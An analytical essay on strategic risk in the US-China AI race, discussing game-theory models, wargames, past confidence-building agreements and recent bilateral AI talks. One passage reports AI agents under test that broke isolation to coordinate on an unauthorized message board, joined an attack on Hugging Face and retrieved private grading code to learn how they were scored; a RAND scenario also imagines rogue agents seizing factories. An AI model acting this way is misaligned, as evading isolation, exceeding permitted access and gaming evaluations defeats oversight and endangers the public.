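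Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, take a similar approach. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whoever wins the race and however fast it goes. Their strategy depends less on Mazarr's forecast, because the same defenses would be useful if progress were sudden.

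### Fear of a permanent lead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could create an extreme version of the commitment problem, in which a growing state cannot credibly promise restraint. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND paper quoted in the newsletter Import AI, argues that the danger of preventive attack depends on leaders believing that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The risk is higher still if they expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

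The quoted finding depends on what political leaders believe about the technology. Import AI took it to mean that the country in the lead is more likely to attack, but a country that is behind has at least as much reason for alarm. The leading country would attack to keep its advantage, and the trailing country to avoid being dominated. Both have reason to act if each thinks the other's next step might be decisive.

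Fear can also make the race more dangerous without any attack. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that if the winner's lead were permanent, each country might launch an unfinished and unsafe system to stop the other from launching first. It calls this the "suicide region", in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear the rival's success more.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, so accelerating development could make the world more stable. MAIM implies the opposite, since a burst of speed would provoke sabotage. Her argument also depends on AGI arriving clearly enough for both governments to know where they stand. If Mazarr is right that AI will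 advance in many uneven steps, the ambiguous period may have no clear end, and hurrying through it would not help.

### What game models of the race add

Formal models of the race make these fears easier to compare because they include explicit assumptions about what each country gains by winning and loses by taking risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models the United States and China as players in a series of games. The first is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating, no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither cheated. In Root's version, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country's best choice is to sabotage the other, so both do.

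In Root's first game, both countries sabotage each other and end up poorer. This is a bleaker result than the one Hendrycks and his coauthors hope for under MAIM, where the threat of sabotage keeps each country from racing and neither has to carry it out.

Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. The two countries might cooperate to keep dangerous AI from spreading, but only when Root includes risks that build up over time and fall on both of them, such as misuse or the spread itself.

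Repeated play often helps players cooperate in textbook games, because a player who cheats today can expect retaliation tomorrow. It is surprising that it does not help here. The following check uses textbook numbers, not Root's. Each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. A player who cheats alone gets 5. Each player cooperates until the other cheats, then cheats forever.

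The discount factor, *d*, measures how much the players care about the future. It is the value today of one point received next round. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*) in total. Cooperating is worth at least as much as cheating when *d* is 0.5 or more, so even moderately patient players can cooperate.

If cheating while the other side cooperates instead wins 20, because it might yield a wonder weapon, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 17/19, or about 0.89. The discount factor also reflects the chance that the game will continue. If a government values next year's gains at 95 percent of this year's, and the contest has a 10 percent chance of ending each year, its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. That is high enough to sustain cooperation when cheating wins 5 but too low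 when it wins 20.

Even this assumes that the victim can still retaliate. If a country could cheat once, win 20 and then collect 5 a round forever because its rival was helpless, no amount of patience would make cooperation worthwhile. Leaders who believe a lead can be permanent are in effect playing that game.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents an earlier RAND model that covers development speed but not sabotage. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development, and one of them is certain to build AGI. The winner gets *A* and the other country gets a smaller benefit, *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger of accidents,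 misuse or conflict.

The outcome depends on whether a country's expected gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), is larger than *c*. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 1.6. The table gives one country's expected payoff when the shared cost is 1 and when it is 3.

| This country's choice | Cost 1, rival goes at normal speed | Cost 1, rival accelerates | Cost 3, rival goes at normal speed | Cost 3, rival accelerates |
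|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 6 | 3.4 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Accelerate | 6.6 | 5 | 4.6 | 3 |

When the cost is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 3, a country prefers normal speed if its rival does the same, but it still accelerates if its rival does, because the danger is already there and holding back only lowers its chance of winning. Greater danger therefore makes cooperation possible but not certain. Each country also needs good reason to believe the other is holding back, so Abraham and colleagues stress ways of verifying it.

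Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In the RAND model, restraint is rational only if the shared danger is large enough and each country trusts the other to see it that way. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments judge the risks alike. If they didn't, one optimistic government would be enough to start the race. For example, if Washington rated the danger at 1 and Beijing rated it at 3, Washington would accelerate whatever Beijing did, and Beijing would have to follow.

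Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, with a chance in each round that AGI arrives. Until then, both countries earn something from ordinary progress. In their simplest version, each country picks a speed and keeps to it, and cooperation lasts only if these interim earnings make up for the temptation to accelerate. With the numbers above and a shared cost of 1, going at normal speed has to earn only about 0.07 more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. The difference has to be 0.6 if the chance is 50 percent and 5.4 if it is 90 percent. An agreement to go slowly would be easiest to keep while AGI seemed far off and hardest just before it arrived.

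Both RAND models show that it is dangerous for the two governments to believe the prize is large and permanent, because that belief encourages racing. They are more likely to show restraint if both recognize a shared danger. Neither model predicts what the governments will do, since nobody knows the real payoffs.

### Accidents and mistaken blame

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about a crisis in which the players, unlike those in the games, do not know who did what. RAND ran it four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former US officials and the rest were researchers. Each group played the cabinet members and other senior officials who advise the president on national security.

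The two-hour exercise had two turns:

1. A huge cyberattack disrupts self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible.
2. A week later, the officials learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows what they want.

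In the first turn, the groups' advice depended on whom they suspected. Participants considered an attack by China an act of war and thought the United States should respond forcefully enough to discourage Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. They thought a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with Beijing to lock down networks. They saw that they could not mobilize against China and ask for its help at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first week might have ruined the response to the real problem.

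Participants found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centers that the attackers might have entered. They wanted faster ways to trace an AI agent to its owner and to tell an accident from an attack. All four groups said international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a rogue AI, and suggested setting up a back channel to Beijing before any crisis.

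The exercise's design limits what it can prove. RAND wanted to find out what officials would need in such a crisis, so it gave them almost none of it. No team played China, and a real Chinese government, facing similar attacks at home, might have suspected Washington. Still, the exercise is useful because it showed a readiness to treat a deadly cyberattack by China as an act of war. Past cyber operations have led to little escalation, partly because no publicly recorded operation has killed many people.

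A milder version of the scenario has since happened. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents built on what others had done to run commands on the company's research computers and retrieve private grading code.

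No government ordered the break-in, and OpenAI did not intend it. The consequences were domestic. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and California sued the company in November, alleging that it should have foreseen the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

If the agents had broken into ModelScope, Alibaba's equivalent of Hugging Face, the Chinese government would have had to interpret the attack. This is conjecture, but Chinese investigators would have found hundreds of programs attacking together and traced them to a leading American AI company, which would have given Beijing good reason to suspect the US government. The true explanation, that the programs were trying to find out how their test was being graded, would probably have been hard to believe.

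OpenAI held most of the evidence that could have cleared Washington. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in exercises with European officials, whose governments knew only what the developer chose to share. It suggests using public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information. A Chinese ministry would have no such leverage over OpenAI and little reason to trust an American investigator such as METR. Washington and Beijing did not agree on a channel for reporting AI incidents until September.

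Beijing would probably not have responded to an attack on Alibaba with force. Most publicly known intrusions between rival states draw no cyber response. US officials were in Chengdu that month to complain about Chinese companies copying American models, and the attack would have given Chinese officials a strong counterargument. Beijing might have demanded an apology, restricted American AI products or quietly hacked OpenAI in return.

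The danger would have been greater if the agents had altered Chinese models or shut down something people depend on. Chinese officials might also have taken the intrusion as preparation for war if they had found it during a standoff over Taiwan. It would be at least as worrying if agents from a Chinese company broke into an American power utility, because US officials who remembered Volt Typhoon would be unlikely to believe it was an accident.

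After the Hugging Face accident, a state that sabotaged a rival's AI project could blame a runaway agent, and the claim would be hard to disprove. That excuse might calm a crisis if the victim preferred to accept it, but it would also make sabotage more tempting and cast doubt on reports of real accidents.

### Crises that begin in other countries

Escalation may be more likely to start with a dispute over another country than with a quarrel about AI itself. Kempkey and colleagues argued that a smaller conflict could draw in the great powers. Such a conflict would affect AI most if it were over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's. US controls already bar China from buying the best of these chips, so a blockade of Taiwan would do more immediate harm to American AI companies than to Chinese ones.

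*Red Kraken* describes an exercise CSIS ran in July 2026 to simulate a crisis over Taiwan. Republican and Democratic members of two House committees played Washington. An AI agent, which CSIS had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played Beijing. The scenario opens in the summer of 2027, with Chinese forces holding their largest military exercise yet around Taiwan and effectively quarantining the island, while US intelligence detects preparations for cyberattacks. An agent trained this way can imitate China's written doctrine and documented operations, but it is a weaker guide to what Chinese leaders would do in a crisis unlike any they have faced.

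That situation would worsen all the dangers described above. Hackers who already had access to an American AI company might use it before they lost it. Leaders who had tolerated a rival's lead might decide that it was too dangerous during a war. Officials would also have the least time and patience to consider whether an intrusion was a mistake.

China's gains in the South China Sea suggest that data centers outside both countries are another risk. China gained most in places where American commitments were unclear and nobody stood in its way. American companies are building data centers in places such as Malaysia, which has no defense treaty with the United States, and Washington has not said how it would respond to an attack on one. Such an attack would not touch American soil and might kill nobody, so Washington would have less reason to respond with force than if the target were in Texas.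 A rival looking for a low-risk way to slow American AI might well start with a data center abroad.

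## What past agreements between rivals achieved

Rivals can agree on how to behave near each other without settling their disputes. They usually do this through confidence-building measures, such as hotlines or notification rules, which lower the risk of misreading each other's actions without limiting weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a successful measure in 1972. The United States and China have agreed on several since 1998, with poorer results. Comparing the two cases gives some idea of what such an agreement needs to work.

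### The navies' agreement of 1972

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that some bumped, and both navies made threatening moves with ships and planes. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow accepted in 1970. Naval staffs negotiated the agreement. According to Smith's encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, they needed only two nine-day sessions because they kept to practical matters and avoided political publicity. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement during President Richard Nixon's visit to Moscow in May 1972.

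The Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, summarizes the terms. A ship watching the other navy must keep a safe distance and stay out of its formations. Crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects toward them or shine lights on their bridges, and pilots may not perform aerobatics above them. Each navy normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft.

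The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement puts no limit on either navy's size or weapons. It originally left out nonmilitary ships, but in a 1973 protocol each side promised not to make mock attacks on them. The agreement applies only outside territorial waters. In February 1988, two American warships sailed through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage, and Soviet ships deliberately bumped both of them to contest that claim.

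A navy that thinks the other has broken the rules complains through the naval attaché, the officer who represents the navy at an embassy, and the two navies review complaints at a yearly meeting. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes a case from April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, when the USS Harlan County was observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The US Navy counted six violations in eight days and protested to the Soviet attaché in Washington. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on May 12.

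A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against skipping the review because the Soviets might claim that the United States had breached the agreement and would have to renegotiate it, and because the review was the proper place to seek redress for violations. The Americans therefore attended, but showed their displeasure by skipping the lavish social events outside Moscow. The Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

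In 1983 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when a kind of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped." The Americans also made some concessions, changing how their pilots approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 Lehman said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s.

This claim comes from one navy's civilian chief, and the easing of tension in the 1970s might explain some of the drop. But the improvement lasted even after relations turned hostile again by 1980, so the agreement probably deserves much of the credit. It has never stopped every dangerous maneuver. Stars and Stripes (2016) reported that the United States used that year's annual meeting to object to several aggressive encounters with Russian ships and planes. Delegations from both navies were still meeting in Moscow in May 2021, according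 to the U.S. Navy (2021).

### Why similar rules did less with China

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defense ministries agreed to hold regular consultations on maritime safety. The meetings closely resemble the Soviet-American reviews, but Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, a study for the US National Defense University, call the agreement vaguer, with no detailed rules of the road. The agreement also did not settle the main dispute, over what foreign forces may do inside a country's exclusive economic zone. China considers American surveillance there hostile and illegal, while the United States and nearly all other countries treat the zone as international waters and airspace.

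Several serious incidents followed. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan Island, and the Chinese pilot died. The two militaries then had no contacts for more than a year. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels harassed an American survey ship, the USNS Impeccable, 75 miles south of Hainan, and a crewman on a trawler apparently tried to snag the ship's towed sonar equipment with a grappling hook.

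Redden and Saunders doubt that better rules would have prevented any of this. International rules against collisions already applied to both countries' ships. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* uses this point to argue against signing any Soviet-style agreement with China. Chinese crews broke the rules on purpose to make surveillance costlier and riskier for the United States.

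They think Moscow agreed in 1972 because it feared that an incident could escalate, because its navy had begun doing much the same surveillance as the American navy, and because relations were improving. In 2012 they found all these motives too weak in China, where leaders tended to think they could control any escalation, but expected this might change over the next 10 to 15 years as China's navy grew and operated farther from home.

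In 2014 China's navy sent a spy ship to watch an American-led exercise off Hawaii. Admiral Samuel Locklear, then head of US forces in the Pacific, welcomed the visit as a sign that China accepted such surveillance as lawful. In April of that year, more than 20 navies, including the Chinese and American ones, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which gives captains standard signals and advises them not to point guns or weapons radar at other ships. In November the two countries' defense ministries signed memoranda on safe encounters and on notice of major military activities. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), they added annexes on air-to-air encounters and crisis communications the following year.

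The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea is voluntary and covers navies, so it leaves out coast guard and militia vessels. In 2015 the American and Chinese coast guards promised only to pursue an arrangement like the one between the two militaries.

Dangerous encounters continued even between forces that the new rules covered. In 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS Decatur in the South China Sea. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts in two years, more than in the decade before. Beijing had cut off the maritime consultations in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. After Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2023 to resume military talks, American officials reported far fewer such intercepts. The written rules were the same throughout, so the drop probably came from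 a decision in Beijing.

### Do safety rules encourage spying?

Chinese officials object to these agreements on principle. They think the danger comes from American forces operating so close to China, and that rules making close surveillance safer will only encourage more of it. In June 2023, at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore, China's defense minister, Li Shangfu, said the way to avoid incidents was for foreign ships and planes to stay away.

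Washington replies that its flights and patrols are lawful and will continue, and that a collision could start a crisis neither country wants, whoever is legally right. It also points out that Chinese ships gather intelligence in other countries' zones. At the same conference, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said dialogue was "not a reward" but a necessity.

The Chinese argument is partly right, since making an activity safer also makes it easier to carry out. But it assumes that danger reduces American surveillance, and there is little sign of that. The United States resumed its flights near China within weeks of the 2001 collision. Harassment has therefore left China with most of the risk of an accident and done little to reduce the spying.

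The same reasoning could apply to computer networks. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a way to explain intrusions quickly, each might feel freer to intrude.

### Hotlines

A hotline is the simplest kind of agreement, because it only gives leaders a way to talk. Washington and Moscow opened theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages traveled. President Lyndon Johnson used it in June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. He told Moscow that the American planes heading toward the ship were going to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was entering the war.

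The record with China is worse. According to a Lawfare post quoted by the national security blog emptywheel (2015), the Chinese military did not respond after the 2001 collision, or on several occasions when the Americans tested the military hotline. The two defense ministries opened their direct telephone line only in 2008, so the Americans must have tried other channels in 2001.

The US-China defense hotline already existed in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington called it a spy balloon, and Beijing said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course. Immediately after the shootdown, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing declined, and its defense ministry said the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

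Americans generally think of a hotline as a safety measure, most valuable when relations are worst. China's explanation suggests that it sees a call more as a courtesy to withhold from a government that has behaved badly. Chinese officers may also be unable to say anything until the party leadership decides its position. Either way, an American official waiting for an answer learns nothing, and might take the silence as a sign that China is preparing to act.

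A hotline agreement does not oblige either side to answer, and there is no meeting where they can complain about an unanswered call. But neither episode led to further violence between the two countries, so a working hotline was not essential to peace.

### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

For years, Chinese hackers had been stealing designs and business secrets from American companies. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking in order to give its companies a competitive advantage.

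The understanding between Obama and Xi on hacking left ordinary spying alone, which suited both countries. Segal and Laskai, in *A New Old Threat*, a brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, explain that it might not protect defense contractors or makers of technology with both civilian and military uses, since a government could say that it hacked them for national security. Obama and Xi also set up a ministerial dialogue to handle complaints twice a year, and a hotline for disputes over how either country had answered requests for help with an investigation.

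At first the understanding seemed to work well. In June 2016, Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that breaches by groups based in China had fallen by 90 percent in two years, so China appeared to be keeping its promise. But the understanding was only nine months old, so most of those two years came before it.

The figures came from the security company FireEye, which had studied 262 intrusions, 182 of them on American networks, by 72 groups that it suspected of being based in China or supporting the Chinese state. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. Intrusions fell further just before Xi's visit, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment during it. Thirteen groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan in the nine months after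 the deal.

FireEye offers several reasons for the decline:

- Xi was putting military hackers under tighter central control, and his campaign against corruption discouraged people from using state resources for their own ends.
- Security companies had exposed Chinese hacking in detail, starting with FireEye's own report on a Chinese army unit in February 2013.
- The United States had begun to punish it. In May 2014, just before the decline, the Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers. In 2015 the Obama administration prepared sanctions.

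The hacking may also have become harder to detect. FireEye has a fuller view of regions where it has more customers. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing was already moving the work from clumsy army units to more skilled hackers in the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence agency. Some of the hacking may also have shifted to other countries. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Kaspersky Labs finding that Chinese hacking of Russia's defense, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

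In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of a Chinese security company with hacking Siemens and two other firms for profit. A year later Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. Yet in the same remarks, reported by the South China Morning Post, he said that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015 and that compliance was not black and white. Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the renewed hacking. Beijing may never have meant to stop, only to avoid getting caught. Or it may have stopped caring about the agreement once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese technology companies.

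The evidence does not show how much the understanding achieved. The decline was well under way before it, and the threat of sanctions produced the understanding, so some of its apparent effect is probably due to American pressure. Its wording also made breaches hard to prove. FireEye found hackers collecting data on navigation technology, which could serve the military or a company, and outsiders could not tell which without learning where the data went.

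### Can clearer law deter gray-zone acts?

The 2015 understanding separated hacking that states would tolerate from hacking they would not. In *Legal Deterrence by Denial* (2025), the political scientist Richard Maass proposes doing the same for the whole gray zone. He argues that international law helped create it. The rule that self-defense requires an armed attack discourages invasion, but it also discourages a forceful reply to anything less.

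Maass would not allow military force against such acts, which he thinks would encourage preemptive attacks and supply a pretext for abuse. Nor does he put much faith in sanctions, because they hurt the countries that impose them and governments hesitate to commit to them in advance. He wants instead to make gray-zone acts harder and less rewarding, which is deterrence by denial. His strategy has three steps:

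1. States would define "gray zone aggression" as the use of unarmed means against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence. Governments that carried it out could then no longer present it as lawful.
2. They would make particular methods, such as sabotage and cyberattacks, international crimes. Agents would have to spend more effort hiding, and the states that employ them would have to pay more for the risk.
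3. They would share intelligence and cooperate on arrests, so that more operations failed.

The 2015 understanding is the case that best supports Maass. Obama had called commercial hacking an act of aggression, prosecutors had charged individual officers, and in November 2015 the Group of Twenty, which includes China and Russia, accepted the norm against such hacking. FireEye then described a smaller but more focused threat, which is roughly what Maass would expect if hiding had become harder. But the remaining hackers were more skilled, and Maass's preferred tools came with a threat of sanctions, which he considers unreliable.

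The South China Sea is a less favorable case. The tribunal's 2016 ruling has not stopped China's tactics from working, and Chinese ships still control Scarborough Shoal. The ruling may have made it harder for Beijing to win acceptance of its claims, and Maass argues that most gray-zone gains eventually depend on such acceptance.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement succeeded without branding anyone an aggressor. US and Soviet naval officers could discuss a dangerous pass over a ship because nobody had to admit to a crime. Maass's third step is the closest to what the two navies did, though they shared complaints rather than intelligence.

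Any state could also invoke a new law. Beijing already calls American surveillance near its coast illegal and could say that chip controls attack its political independence. Maass concedes that Washington has often used gray-zone methods and dislikes limiting its own options, and that China, Russia and Iran may refuse to join. He suggests starting with groups of willing states, which might protect them from some sabotage but would not be an agreement between rivals.

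### The conditions that recur

The table compares the agreements on four conditions, all of which the most successful one met.

| Agreement | Shared fear of accident | Rules on conduct | Can both sides see a breach? | Professional channel in regular use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Strong | Detailed | Yes | Yes, even after the invasion of Afghanistan | Fewer incidents |
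| Maritime consultations, 1998 | Weak in Beijing | Vague | Yes | Interrupted in political disputes | Little visible effect |
| Naval code and memoranda, 2014 | Moderate | Detailed, but voluntary | Yes | Same consultations | Varied with politics |
| US-China defense hotline | Weak in Beijing | None | Yes, the call goes unanswered | No | Failed in 2023 |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | None, since theft is deliberate | One rule, which depends on intent | Seldom | Meant to meet twice a year | Uncertain; theft later resumed |

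A shared fear of accidents seems to matter most in making such rules work. Chinese and American crews can see each other's breaches and have had detailed rules since 2014, but the rules don't restrain anyone who thinks danger is useful. Redden and Saunders would add that each side must also engage in the activity the rules protect. The Soviet navy accepted rules for surveillance once it was doing plenty of its own.

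Rules on conduct are easier to accept than limits on strength because neither side has to give up an advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, kept building warships after their 1972 agreement. The 2015 understanding is a partial exception because China agreed to give up something valuable, while the United States, which said it did not steal for its companies, gave up little. A bargain that requires one side to give up much more than the other probably needs a threat behind it and may last only as long as the threat does.

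Regular meetings kept the 1972 agreement separate from the wider quarrel. Cifrino's advice in 1980 was important because canceling the review whenever relations are bad leaves a navy without it when it is needed. China suspends military contacts in protest, as it did in 2022, and that habit may do more harm than any gap in the agreements' wording.

Applying these conditions to AI means reasoning by analogy. The most promising condition is the fear of accidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, both governments have reason to want a quick way to tell each other that an intrusion was not deliberate. Officers or engineers who already talk regularly could do this more easily than ministers who do not.

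Smuggling and distillation look more like the hacking of 2015. Companies do both deliberately, the gains are valuable, and the copying mostly goes in one direction. Breaches would also be harder to detect than a destroyer 45 yards away. An agreement on them would face the difficulties that weakened the Obama-Xi understanding, without the shared fear that kept American and Soviet admirals talking.

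## What the US and China have agreed on AI safety

Between November 2023 and November 2026, American and Chinese leaders agreed to hold talks on AI, to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and to warn each other about AI incidents. According to the United States, they also agreed to keep humans involved in major military actions. None of these commitments is in a treaty, and the September 2026 text that created the warning channel has only three sentences about AI.

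### Geneva and Lima, 2024

On November 15, 2023, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed at an estate south of San Francisco to start government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023).

The AI talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The State Department's acting envoy for critical technology and a National Security Council official led the American team, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese team, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The two sides discussed the risks of AI and how to govern it internationally, according to Sun's *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026). The Americans also raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions.

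Each government then published its own summary. Washington called the talks "candid and constructive" and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results "modest".

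Biden and Xi went further in Lima that November, affirming the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their summaries of the meeting. Before the September 2026 talks, Asia Society described it as the only concrete understanding the two countries had reached on AI.

The Lima statement required no new commitment from Washington, since the United States had made the same promise for itself in 2022 and had been pressing China to match it. The statement still addresses a real temptation to automate launch decisions, as some teams in Schneider's wargames did. But it covers only the decision itself. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a president could order a launch in response and still comply with what Biden and Xi agreed.

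The Geneva talks had no second session. Asia Society notes that the channel ended with the change of administration in Washington, as did the State Department post whose holder had helped lead it. American naval officers, by contrast, kept meeting their Soviet counterparts under successive presidents.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

President Trump and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced the agreement on May 19, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By July, four people had told Reuters that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the talks for the United States. One analyst expected the two sides to start by defining basic terms, such as "frontier model" (one of the most advanced models), according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set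 to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

The first session took place in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington, as part of the eighth round of trade talks. Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that China's commerce ministry described it as a dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

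At their summit, Trump and Xi approved a communication channel for AI incidents, and both governments published the outcome on September 26. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text in English.

| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese text |
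|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of such an agreement |

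The two versions are otherwise so similar that negotiators probably agreed on a common text, which each government then adapted to its own vocabulary. The difference may be harmless, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But most researchers use the term for AI far beyond human ability, and no incident so far has involved such AI. A Chinese official who wanted to ignore an American alert, or an American official who wanted to avoid sending one, could claim that a runaway agent was not a "super intelligence" incident.

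The militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If an AI agent got into a military network, officials would have to decide which of the two new lines to use.

China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). US officials were less enthusiastic. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

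### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use their next meeting to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstanding between the two systems, and that nobody should have illusions about their differences.

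On Monday, November 16, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including rented ones. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that Thursday. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that they held hands and hugged briefly but left the disputes over AI chips unresolved.

Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed on military AI, but he gave two versions of the agreement, AsiaOne reported. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, no "major military operation" should start without a human. Warships of both navies carry guns that can fire at an incoming missile without a person approving each shot, because a person would be too slow. Only the second version would allow this.

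The Chinese account includes neither version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), quotes Xi in much the same terms and says Trump listed super intelligence, along with farm goods and energy, as an area for more cooperation. Neither report mentions military decisions.

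Xi may have agreed to a rule on military AI and preferred not to publicize it, or Bessent may have turned Xi's general remark about human control into something more specific. After Lima, both governments published the same commitment, so an outsider could hold either of them to it. They have not done this for the Shenzhen understanding.

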